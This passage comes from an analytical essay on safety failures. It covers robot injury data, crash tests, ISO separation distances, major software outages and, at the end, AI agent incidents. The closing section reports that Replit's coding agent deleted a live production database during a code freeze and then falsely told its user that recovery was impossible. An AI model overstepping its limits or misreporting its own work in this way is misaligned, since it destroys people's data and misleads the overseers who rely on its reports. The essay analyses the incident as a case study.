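Employers in most US states must report to OSHA when a worker loses an eye, has an amputation or is hospitalized. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. Pinching or pinning was among the most common mechanisms with stationary robots, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. Sanders and colleagues concluded that guards and sensors need to detect individual hands and feet, not only whole people.

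The largest collection of robot-related injuries, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. Many had little to do with a robot's movement. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and a tenth from slips and falls. In at least 19% of claims, the robot had no power.

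Suresh and Layne used the same classification of injury events, so their figures can be set side by side:

| What happened | US deaths, 1992–2017 (Layne) | Ohio claims, 2001–2020 (Suresh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in or compressed by something | 25 (61%) | 144 (13%) |
| Struck by something | 5 (12%) | 301 (28%) |
| Struck against something | 0 | 165 (15%) |
| Anything else | 11 (27%) | 466 (43%) |

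There are about six Ohio claims for every American death from being caught, and 60 for every death from being struck. The two sets cover different places and years, so neither ratio is a death rate. But that mismatch is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, which suggests that being trapped is far more dangerous than being hit. Robot size may explain part of the difference, if the robots that trap people tend to be bigger. The table doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the machine's strength and how much from the wall behind the victim, which impact tests can measure.

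South Korean figures show a similar mix. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, studied 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019. Robots caught or crushed people in 52% of them and collided with people in 36%. They identified workers' unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 accidents and argued that companies should assess operators' personal traits and stress alongside the physical hazards.

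The largest group within "unsafe behaviour", with 148 accidents, is "access to dangerous places or parts". This category reflects the layout as much as the person's behaviour, because people can walk into a dangerous place only if someone has left it open. In two of Lee and colleagues' three case-study workplaces, people worked within two metres of a robot with no barrier. Stress and haste are surely causes too, and managers can address both, but they affect how often people get within reach of a robot more than what happens to them there.

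### Why maintenance defeats interlocks

An interlocked gate protects people as long as nobody needs to be inside, which is the case in normal production. When a part jams or a sensor gets dirty, somebody has to go in, and sometimes the robot has to keep its power so that the person can steer it free, as Holbrook was doing. Workers then have to open the guard, switch it off or go around it when someone is closest to the machine.

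The maintenance jobs are often small. Layne could identify the type of maintenance in 17 of his 24 cases, and 12 of these were unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A full shutdown may well take longer than a job like this, which makes skipping it tempting. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the Korean accidents happened during maintenance and 46% during operation, but the operation cases involved abnormal tasks, such as removing foreign material without stopping the robot properly, that could easily have been classed as maintenance.

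A jammed robot is often still on, with its program paused until some condition is met, such as a clear sensor or a part in the right place. The worker's job is to meet that condition, so a successful repair can restart the robot while the worker is still next to it. The Patriot battery that shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18 worked in much the same way, because it already had a target when its launcher became ready.

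On 18 June 2016, 20-year-old Regina Elsea and three co-workers entered a robot cell at a car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, to clear a sensor fault, and a robot restarted abruptly and fatally crushed her, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Hyundai, Kia parts maker, Joon LLC failed to protect workers from crushing* (2023). Inspectors cited the employer for 51 safety violations, 48 of them wilful. The company pleaded guilty to a charge related to her death, and a federal court ordered it to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*.

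Layne describes three more investigated deaths. A robotic platform struck a worker after a light sensor was accidentally tripped. A moulding machine began its automatic cycle while someone was on top of the robot looking for tools. A laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a warehouse worker who was removing debris from it. Nobody had properly shut down or locked off any of these machines.

In lockout, the standard safeguard, each worker cuts the power and fits a personal lock so that neither a colleague nor a sensor can restart the machine. Lockout would probably have saved Elsea, and it would have prevented the Japanese death in which a colleague started the welding robot. But it works only if workers do it every time, even for a 30-second job, and it can't help when the repair itself requires the robot to move.

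NIOSH's 1984 alert had already listed measures for those cases, including instruments that let staff diagnose a fault from outside the cell, slower robot speeds, and a second worker standing by to switch the robot off. It also recommended backing up the gate with motion detectors, light curtains or pressure-sensitive floors. These detect people rather than whether a door is open, so they would have been more likely to detect the die-cast operator walking through the gap or Holbrook climbing into zone 140. They are not a complete safeguard, because a technician who needs a moving robot will have to switch some of them off.

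### What the counts leave out

More than half of the deaths happened during maintenance, but this does not prove that an hour of maintenance is more dangerous than an hour of anything else near a robot. That depends on how much of people's time within reach goes on maintenance, which nobody has measured. If the share is *p*, then Layne's 24 maintenance deaths and 17 others imply that maintenance is

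(24 / 17) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

times as deadly per hour. With *p* at 5%, the answer is about 27 times. At 30% it is about three times, and at 60% maintenance is no more dangerous than other work. Since fences keep people away from robots during production, the true share could be quite high. The danger would still be real, but it would come from being within reach at all, and not from anything special about repairs.

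The same gap undermines most comparisons between workplaces. Sanderson and colleagues worried about small companies that bought second-hand robots and fitted them into old production lines. Layne found that 71% of the deaths happened at employers with more than 100 staff, but large companies own most of the robots, so this doesn't show that small companies are safer. In Ohio, 336 claims involved robots without cages and 150 involved caged ones. These counts are weak evidence of whether cages work, because nobody knows how many robots of each kind there were, and more than half of the claims did not record whether the robot was caged.

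Trends are also hard to interpret without reliable counts of the workers and robots involved. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable counts of employees. The deaths Layne counted stayed roughly level, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed a similar trend, the risk per robot has fallen a great deal.

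ACSH's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health* summarises a study in which an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 12 fewer injuries per 1,000 full-time workers. The study found no effect on more severe injuries. The figures cover all injuries at work, not only those that robots cause, so the fall probably reflects robots taking over dangerous or repetitive jobs. The lack of an effect on severe injuries could mean that robots replace many small accidents with a few bad ones. Severe injuries are also rare, so a modest change would be hard to detect.

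The most important missing figure for judging severity is the number of near misses. Layne's data cover only deaths, so they cannot show how often someone stood in a running robot's path and walked away. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* calls for a standard way to classify robot injuries, and Layne reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the census, is considering separate codes for robots. These changes would make injury counts more accurate, but they would not have recorded the die-cast operator's earlier trips into the envelope, which investigators learned about only because he was killed on the last one.

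## Impact tests and safety distances

Researchers cannot use injury records to separate the effect of a robot's strength from the effect of a wall behind the victim, because both differ from one accident to the next. In a laboratory, they can keep the robot, its speed and its path the same and change only whether the body it hits is free to move. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have done this in computer simulations and with crash-test dummies on the German Automobile Club's test equipment.

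### Four robots and a dummy's head

In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) compared four robot arms by having each strike a dummy head, or a simpler device that imitates one, at up to 2 metres per second, a fast walking pace. The lightest was a 14 kg DLR arm designed to work alongside people. The others were industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg.

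They scored the blows with the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car testing. It takes the head's average acceleration over a short stretch of time, in multiples of gravity, raises it to the power 2.5 and multiplies it by the length of that stretch. The score is the highest value for any such stretch. Scores below 650 are in the safest band for cars. At 2 m/s none of the robots came close to that limit, and the chance of a serious head injury was at most about 0.15%. Even at 3.7 m/s the largest robot scored only 246, which implies a 3.6% chance of such an injury.

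Weight hardly mattered once the robot was much heavier than a head. The two heaviest robots had almost the same scores, although one weighs ten times as much as the other. This is because being hit by an enormous robot at 2 m/s is much like walking into a wall at that speed. A volunteer was also uninjured when he let the light arm hit him on the head at up to 1.5 m/s and on the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s.

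The criterion was a poor guide to smaller injuries because car engineers designed it to detect life-threatening ones. Haddadin and colleagues estimated that a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 m/s could break some of the weaker bones of the face, even if the head is free to move. They assumed the highest bone stiffness in the literature, so the real threshold speed is probably higher.

A free chest is also less safe than a free head at higher speeds. In *The "DLR Crash Report"* (2009), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues found that the two heaviest robots, at a little over 4 m/s, compressed the dummy's chest to a potentially lethal degree even though nothing was behind it. The trunk was too heavy to move out of the way in time, so its inertia partly held it in place, as a wall would.

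### What a wall behind the head changes

Haddadin and colleagues then simulated the same four robots hitting a head that could not move, with each robot braking as hard as it could from the moment of contact. Their model treats the bone as a spring between two masses. If the head is free, the peak force is

*F*(free) = *v* × √(*K* × *M*ᵣ*M*ₕ / (*M*ᵣ + *M*ₕ))

where *v* is the speed of the impact, *K* the stiffness of the bone, *M*ₕ the mass of the head and *M*ᵣ the mass of the robot as felt at the point of contact, which is usually less than its total weight. A clamped head behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, and the formula becomes

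*F*(clamped) = *v* × √(*K* × *M*ᵣ)

When *M*ᵣ is very large, it drops out of the first formula and leaves only the mass of the head, whereas the force in the second formula grows without limit as the robot gets heavier.

The table gives the force on the forehead at 2 m/s. The clamped figures are from the simulations. The free figures are estimates from the first formula, using a head of 4.5 kg and a stiffness of a million newtons per metre. That stiffness closely reproduces the clamped figures for the three heavier robots.

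| Robot's weight | Mass felt at contact | Free head (estimate) | Clamped head (simulation) | Clamped compared with free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | About 4 kg | 2.9 kN | 3.5 kN | 1.2 times |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 3.6 kN | 6.9 kN | 1.9 times |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 4.1 kN | 16.3 kN | 4 times |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 4.2 kN | 86.3 kN | 20 times |

A force of 1 kN is roughly the weight of a 100 kg person. In the simulations, every clamped blow except the lightest robot's was enough to break the forehead. No real head would experience the largest force, 86 kN, because the bone would break long before the force got that high, and the model stops being valid once the bone breaks.

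This strongly supports the weak version of the claim, but the wall's effect depends on the machine, because the wall multiplies the force by √(1 + *M*ᵣ/*M*ₕ). A wall behind someone working with the 14 kg arm adds about a fifth to the force, while one behind someone working with the largest robot can make an impact fatal that would otherwise only bruise. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, concluded that designers should make robots lighter. The other remedy is to remove the wall, which helps most with robots that can't be made light.

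The clamped blows were simulated, and the physical tests with a dummy gave less consistent results. Haddadin and colleagues put a barrier behind a seated dummy and raised it from 80 to 160 mm. The force compressing the neck rose from 670 to 1,296 newtons, but the sideways force and the bending of the neck showed no clear trend. Most of the injury measures were lower than with no barrier. The researchers think this was because the dummy was sitting in a slightly different place, which shows how hard it is to change only one thing in a crash test.

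### Measuring the same blow twice

Later experiments with smaller robots come closer to a matched pair. *A New Conversion Method to Evaluate the Hazard Potential of Collaborative Robots* (2021) reports tests in which three commercial arms hit a force gauge at up to 0.65 m/s. In one set of tests the gauge was bolted down, and in the other it could slide along a rail and was weighted to between 4 and 22 kg. The robots, speeds and padding were the same in both sets. The force was significantly lower when the gauge could slide, and it decreased with the sliding mass.

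The researchers used these results to check a formula for converting one force into the other:

*F*(free) = *F*(clamped) × √(*M*ₕ / (*M*ₕ + *M*ᵣ))

This is the ratio the DLR model implies. Across more than 1,000 measurements, the formula overestimated the free force by 13% on average but underestimated it in about one case in ten.

Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, ran similar comparisons on living people. A pendulum struck parts of volunteers' bodies, first pinned and then free, with different weights and speeds. *Collision Tests in Human-Robot Cooperation* reports that a simple impact model reproduced the relationship between the forces in the pinned and free cases very well across 19,000 measurements. An ethics commission approved the tests, so they could show the effects of low forces but not of forces that break bones. For severe injuries, researchers still depend on dummies,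 cadavers and simulations.

Impact tests use imperfect substitutes for living people. The standard dummy's neck is much stiffer than a human neck, so it predicts neck injuries poorly. Strength measurements from cadavers vary widely, and Haddadin and colleagues warn against applying them to children or elderly people. The experiments also stop when the robot and the body separate, although a person who is knocked over may hit their head on the floor or the next machine. A "free" impact in an open hall may therefore end as a constrained one. The DLR team left these secondary impacts for future work.

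### Stopping or pushing on

The DLR experiments also varied what the robot did after contact. In some runs it continued along its programmed path, and in others it detected the collision and reacted, for example by going limp. Varying this response is about as close as an impact test comes to changing a machine's objective.

The robot's reaction did not change the injury scores in a fast, free blow to the head. The force peak lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds and was practically over before the robot's joints detected the load. Triggering the reaction from a faster sensor at the tip of the arm did not help either, because the motors could not absorb the energy quickly enough. A soft cover on the robot did reduce the impact, because it acts during the blow.

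A robot arm can also cause serious injury by clamping someone slowly. When the arm is nearly straight, a small turn of its joints barely moves its end but can push with great force, as a person can push harder with an almost locked elbow. The upper jaw breaks at about 660 newtons in the team's model. A slow, rigid version of the 14 kg arm that did not react to contact could break a clamped jaw even if contact began more than 27 cm before the arm was fully straight. Collision detection confined the danger to roughly the last 2 cm.

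In dummy tests, the light arm compressed a clamped chest by up to 12 mm, more than twice as much as in the fast, free impacts but within the tolerated limit. Both reactions the team tried reduced the force considerably. This supports the advice Sanderson and colleagues gave after the 1984 death in Michigan, to make robots reverse when they meet an obstruction.

What the robot does after contact matters a great deal for a trapped person and hardly at all for someone it hits in passing, because the layout determines whether there is time for any correction to help. In a clamp, a robot that finishes its movement instead of giving way can break a bone.

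### Two kinds of contact in the standards

Safety standards for robots make the same distinction between free and trapped bodies. A 2016 technical specification by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines *quasi-static contact* as contact in which the robot can clamp part of the body against something else, fixed or moving. In *transient contact*, the body part is not clamped and can recoil. The names are a little misleading, because a fast blow to someone with a wall behind them counts as quasi-static. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) seems clearer, because it lists how the force changes over time and how the body is constrained as two separate features.

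The 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, allows most parts of the body to take twice as much force in a brief impact as when clamped. For a hand, the limits are 280 newtons in an impact and 140 when clamped. The difference in permitted speed is larger. In a simulation for the 2021 study, one arm could move at 0.27 m/s without exceeding 280 newtons when it hit a fixed gauge, and 62% faster, at about 0.44 m/s, when it hit a free 22 kg mass. Force rises in proportion to speed, so the 140-newton limit for a clamped hand would slow the arm to about 0.14 m/s. The same arm could therefore move at least three times as fast if nothing stood behind the hand. A real hand weighs far less than 22 kg, which would allow a higher speed.

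The specification limits pressure as well as force. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad surfaces such as a padded arm. A force of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres, but 140 newtons per square centimetre when applied through an edge of one square centimetre. DGUV (2019), a report by the German Social Accident Insurance, combines the two limits in a curve that gives the maximum permissible force for each contact area.

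These limits all concern pain more than injury. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) note that the limits address the onset of pain from blunt impacts and are difficult to apply to edged or pointed objects. They add that the most severe injuries occur in constrained contact, where crushing is possible. ISO expected its 2016 values to change. Since then, DGUV has funded tests on more than 100 volunteers, and researchers have used the results to calculate force and pressure limits for constrained and unconstrained contact at all 29 body points listed in the specification.

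ISO (2025) moved most of the specification into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installed robots. An annex keeps separate limits for the two kinds of contact, as guidance rather than a requirement. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because, in ISO's view, only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the workpieces, the program and the machinery around the robot. An arm that is safe in the middle of a room might not be safe next to a press, and a certificate for the arm alone could not show the difference. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard can presume that they meet the corresponding requirements of EU machinery law.

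### The separation formula

Force limits are realistic only for light, slow robots. For the others, the standards require that the machine has stopped before anybody can reach it. A sensor such as a light curtain marks a line around the hazard, and the question is how far out that line must be. For years the usual formula, from the standard ISO 13855, was

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

where *S* is the distance between the sensor and the hazard, *K* the speed at which a person approaches, *T* the time from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine is safe, and *C* an allowance for how far somebody can reach past the sensor before it notices.

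The current edition, published in November 2024, splits the allowance in two. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*ds + *Z*

in which *D*ds is the reaching distance and *Z* covers things like measurement errors and brakes that weaken with use. Robot builders have to look at both editions for now, because ISO 10218-2 came out three months later but still refers to the 2010 edition by date.

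The standard assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a speed of 2 m/s for hands and arms. If a machine takes half a second to stop, a walking person covers

1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.8 m

before it does. With an allowance of 0.85 m, roughly the length of an arm, the sensor would have to be 1.65 m from the hazard. If the machine took a full second, the distance before the allowance would double to 1.6 m. Every extra tenth of a second costs 16 cm of floor.

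The formula also gives the longest stopping time that a given distance allows. If a cramped workshop has only 0.4 m to spare after the allowances, the machine must stop within a quarter of a second. Each extra second of time to correction requires as much extra distance as a person walks in that second. In terms of the earlier bound on harm, the formula keeps the number of people within reach at zero until the time to correction has run out.

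Heavier robots need more room because they are harder to stop. DLR's web page *Safe Robots* (2007) links the danger of clamping by larger robots to their braking distance. A robot that moves towards the person while braking also uses up space, and the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a version of the formula that adds this distance. The next table applies it to a hypothetical robot that brakes at 5 m/s².

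| Robot's speed | Delay before braking | Time to stop | Person walks | Robot travels | Distance needed before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.60 m | 1.40 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 1.44 m | 1.40 m | 2.84 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.20 m | 0.68 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.15 s | 0.24 m | 0.03 m | 0.27 m |

Halving the robot's speed roughly halves the space it needs. A sensor that responds 0.4 seconds slower doubles that space, even with the same robot and brakes. The last row uses 0.25 m/s, the highest speed that ISO 10218-2 allows in reduced-speed operation.

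### What the formula takes for granted

A safety distance protects people only if the sensor detects them and the machine stops. ISO 10218-2 separately requires the stopping function to be reliable. IBF Solutions lists "performance level d" as the default for a protective stop. This level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Designers may choose a different level if they do a fuller risk assessment.

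ISO 13855 does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards a machine (ISO, 2024). Somebody running at 3 m/s would cross the 0.8 m in the example in 0.27 seconds and arrive almost a quarter of a second before the machine stopped. The standard also does not cover mechanical parts that fail or objects that a machine throws out, so it would have been of little use at Lohatla.

It also assumes that people approach from outside. Designers have to check whether somebody could get over, under or around the sensor, as the Michigan operator got past the gate. If a whole body fits past the sensor, a person may be standing inside when the machine restarts, and the distance to the sensor does not help. For such places, the standard requires additional protection against an unexpected restart, the event that killed Regina Elsea.

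## Outages caused by automated software

A safety distance works because a person needs time to walk to a machine, but a faulty file can reach computers on every continent within minutes. One program can also halt others that depend on it, even if they exchange only messages. Companies that run such systems often publish detailed accounts of their failures, which help to distinguish what triggered an outage, how it spread and what determined its final size.

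### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells businesses security software called Falcon, which uses a program on each computer, called a sensor, to watch for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated sensors. It released new program code first to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out small files called Rapid Response Content, which list new attack patterns, without these stages, and customers had little control over when they arrived.

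CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch between a template for detecting one kind of attack, which had 21 fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every test and the first four sets of patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read a value for it. On 19 July, a new file required a real comparison in that field. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had passed the file because it was also written to expect 21 values.

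CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, or about 109,000 per minute over those 78 minutes. Macs, machines with older sensors, and computers that were offline throughout were unaffected, so the total depended on how many Windows machines with a recent sensor were online in that window. The total could have been higher at another hour, since the release came just after midnight in New York and before office hours in Europe.

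Simultaneous release explains why so many machines failed. Each failure was severe because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. If an ordinary program reads a value that doesn't exist, it closes and the user opens it again. Kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application" (Microsoft, *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*, 2024), so the same error there stops the whole computer.

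The sensor also loads early in the start-up process, to catch malware that does the same. The faulty file was on the disk, so many machines crashed again on restarting, before they could download a correction. Withdrawing the file protected only machines that had not yet received it. For the rest, somebody generally had to start each computer in a recovery mode and remove the file. Microsoft (2024) assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to work around the clock and released a recovery tool. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the malfunction, though CrowdStrike had stopped it from spreading in little more than an hour.

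The crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they belonged to airlines, banks, media companies and hospitals, among others. If it had hit the same number of home computers, it would have inconvenienced many people but grounded few aircraft.

The software that failed was itself a safeguard, like the piece of zirconium that blocked the coolant in the Fermi reactor. The features that made it effective also made its failure severe. It ran in the kernel so that attackers could not easily disable it, and it received frequent updates to keep pace with them.

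### Releasing to everyone at once

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, made the sensor check the list's length before reading from it, and added tests. It also began releasing new files in stages, first to a small "canary" group and then to wider rings of customers, with a wait between stages. This limits the damage from faults that nobody has anticipated. Customers can now choose when and where to accept new files.

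How much it limits the damage depends on the waiting time. Suppose 8.5 million machines are due to receive a faulty file and the company needs 78 minutes to notice and stop it.

| Release plan | Machines with the faulty file after 78 minutes |
|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 8.5 million |
| 0.1% first, doubling every 10 minutes | About 1.1 million |
| 1% first, then a two-hour wait | 85,000 |
| 0.1% first, then a two-hour wait | 8,500 |

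The second plan has many stages but still reaches over a million machines, because each stage begins before anyone has learned from the previous one. The wait between stages has to be longer than the time it takes to find and correct a fault, just as a light curtain has to be far enough from a robot for the robot to stop before a person reaches it.

A two-hour pause in rolling out a security update leaves 99% of customers without protection against an attack that may already be under way. But the file in this case was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a delay would probably have done little harm.

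Staging also catches only faults that show up quickly in a small group. The sensor code with the mismatch had gone through a staged release in February 2024, and nothing happened because no file yet used the 21st field.

Microsoft and CrowdStrike disagree about the other cause of severity, running the sensor in the kernel. Microsoft advises security companies to keep only a minimal part of their software there and to move the rest, including the code that reads content files, to where Windows can recover from a crash. CrowdStrike replies that Windows does not yet support a robust security product without a kernel driver for at least some functions. The two positions are compatible, though each puts more of the burden on the other company and Microsoft sells a competing product. Microsoft's advice fits this fault well because the crash happened while the sensor was reading content.

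### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage from groups of data centres called regions. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB, a widely used database service, in the Northern Virginia region. The cause was an empty entry in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses.

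According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these lists independently, so that the service can survive the loss of one copy.

That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted outdated plans, including the old one now in use. This removed every address for the service, and with the active plan gone, none of the Enactors could apply another. Staff had to repair the entry by hand.

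Each program worked as designed, as did the legs and software of the Mars Polar Lander. The duplication AWS had added for resilience made the conflict between the programs possible.

The fault spread to other AWS services that used DynamoDB, so customers had trouble launching virtual servers, running call centres and signing in. Customers of a data-analysis service in every region could not run queries with certain logins, because the software in each region relied on a system in Virginia to look up user groups. According to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025), the messaging app Signal was down for hours. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate users because a system holding account data sent it invalid responses. The site's designers had planned only for that system failing to respond.

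Looser coupling elsewhere limited the outage. Virtual servers that were already running continued to work, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those.

Staff restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., after two hours and 37 minutes. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so more than four-fifths of it came after the first repair.

The longest delay began with the system that manages the physical servers. It has to renew a "lease" on each server every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. The leases expired during the outage, and afterwards the system tried to renew them all. There were so many that requests timed out before it finished them, and each failure added a new request, so the system stayed busy without making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to restrict incoming work and restart the machines,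 which cleared the queue, and all the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

Servers could then launch again, but another backlog delayed their network connections. An automatic health check tested new servers before their connections were ready, classified healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. This was another safeguard that made things worse, because it treated a network delay as an equipment failure. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

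AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the conflict. It also planned to limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove, and to limit incoming work based on queue length. These two limits would help regardless of what caused the next failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure in the same region, in 2015, that also spread to dependent services.

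### A deletion that took its time

In the Cloudflare outage of February 2026, the fault spread slowly enough for a person to stop it partway. Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies, some of which bring their own blocks of addresses, called prefixes. Cloudflare announces these prefixes to the rest of the internet, and if it stops announcing them, nobody can reach the services behind them.

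*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated job for removing prefixes that customers no longer wanted. Cloudflare had written the job as part of "Fail Small", a programme meant to make changes to its network safer. The job queried a database for prefixes awaiting deletion but left the filter's value blank. The database treated the blank as no filter and returned every customer prefix, and the job began deleting them. The job had enough access to delete them all, a problem that also arises with AI agents.

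The deletions at Cloudflare began at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped the job at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes, or about 22 a minute. At that rate, it would have removed all of them in about three and a quarter hours. Under the bound on harm given earlier, time was the limiting factor, and stopping the job ten minutes sooner would have spared about 220 prefixes.

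CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its file and Cloudflare took 50 to stop its job, so the companies reacted at broadly similar speeds. But CrowdStrike's file went to all its customers at once, while Cloudflare's job worked through a list. That gradual pace was apparently luck and not a planned safeguard. Cloudflare now intends to add a circuit breaker that halts changes that are too fast or too broad.

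Recovery also depended on whether a prefix had lost its settings. Customers could re-enable their own prefixes if Cloudflare had only withdrawn them. About 300 prefixes had also lost their settings, and engineers had to restore those settings across the whole network, which took until 23:03.

Another outage that year began on 12 November 2026, when a defect in Windows made some of Microsoft's email gateway servers stop responding under heavy traffic. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The system then automatically redistributed traffic from the failed servers to the remaining ones. This is sensible when a single server fails for an unrelated reason, but when load causes the failures, it can make the remaining servers fail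 too. When half of a group has failed, each remaining server carries twice its usual share, and when 80% has failed, five times. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers went down. The defect had been present since July without causing trouble. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

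### What operators' reports can show

Operators report on outages quickly and often in great detail. CrowdStrike published its first review five days after the crash and a full analysis within three weeks, whereas the board of inquiry into Lohatla took three months and its full report was never published. Outsiders can sometimes check operators' reports, as Microsoft did when it examined crash data from customers' machines and confirmed CrowdStrike's explanation.

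Early accounts of an outage can be wrong. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which drew on Microsoft's interim report, told readers that their email was not lost, though it advised them to check that important messages had arrived. Microsoft's final report, four days later, said some messages were never delivered, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Cloudflare's account of its outage is inconsistent, giving a total length of six hours and seven minutes but a timeline that adds up to an hour less.

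The larger problem is that the party at fault chooses what to explain. CrowdStrike traces the crash down to the memory address, but it says little about why it released code in stages but not content, beyond the need to respond to threats at "operational speed". Its analysis simply lists the finding that "Each Template Instance should be deployed in a staged rollout". An independent board would probably have asked who decided against staging content releases and whether anyone objected.

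Operators can also measure failed requests and withdrawn prefixes more easily than harm. AWS reports that callers to companies that used its call-centre service heard busy tones or silence, but it does not say how many were calling about something urgent.

Small failures rarely get a report. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect, and it lists 18 since 2011. Eleven concern the Northern Virginia region. That region may have more faults than others, or more services may depend on it, which would make the same fault more harmful there. The list is not enough to tell which, because it omits faults that stayed small. Even large failures can go unexplained. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected nine outages from one week in November 2026 and could find no account of what had failed at Anthropic, United Airlines or Marriott.

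## Incidents with AI agents

Cloudflare's deletion job ran steps its programmers had written, one of which contained a blank, whereas an AI agent works out its steps as it goes. The agent's language model can only produce text, so a surrounding program runs some of that text as commands and returns the results, and the model then writes the next command. What an agent can harm therefore depends on what that program can do. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine which accounts and databases it can use. Network connections determine which machines it can contact. Shared storage, such as a public code library, can spread its mistakes to machines it never contacts. Together these form the agent's layout. Unlike the gap in the rails at the Michigan die-casting plant, this layout is invisible, and in several of the best-documented incidents the people in charge were wrong about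 it.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software-as-a-service companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. Both sides described the event in posts that SFist (2025) reproduces, so the main facts are not in dispute. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund.

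The agent could access the live database because Replit did not keep it separate from the development database. Masad promised that separation as one of the fixes. The freeze evidently did not restrict the agent's access. It was an instruction that worked only as long as the agent complied, whereas an interlock would have made the deletion impossible.

Nothing stopped the agent before it had finished, so the loss depended on whether the database could be restored. The agent told Lemkin that this was impossible, but he tried a rollback to an earlier state anyway and got the data back, according to Jack Vanlightly's account on a software blog. Replit's documentation said that a rollback also reverses database changes, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records "significant data loss", but its entry adds that the agent's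 wrong advice delayed the recovery. This implies that there was a recovery, so the lasting loss was probably time and trust.

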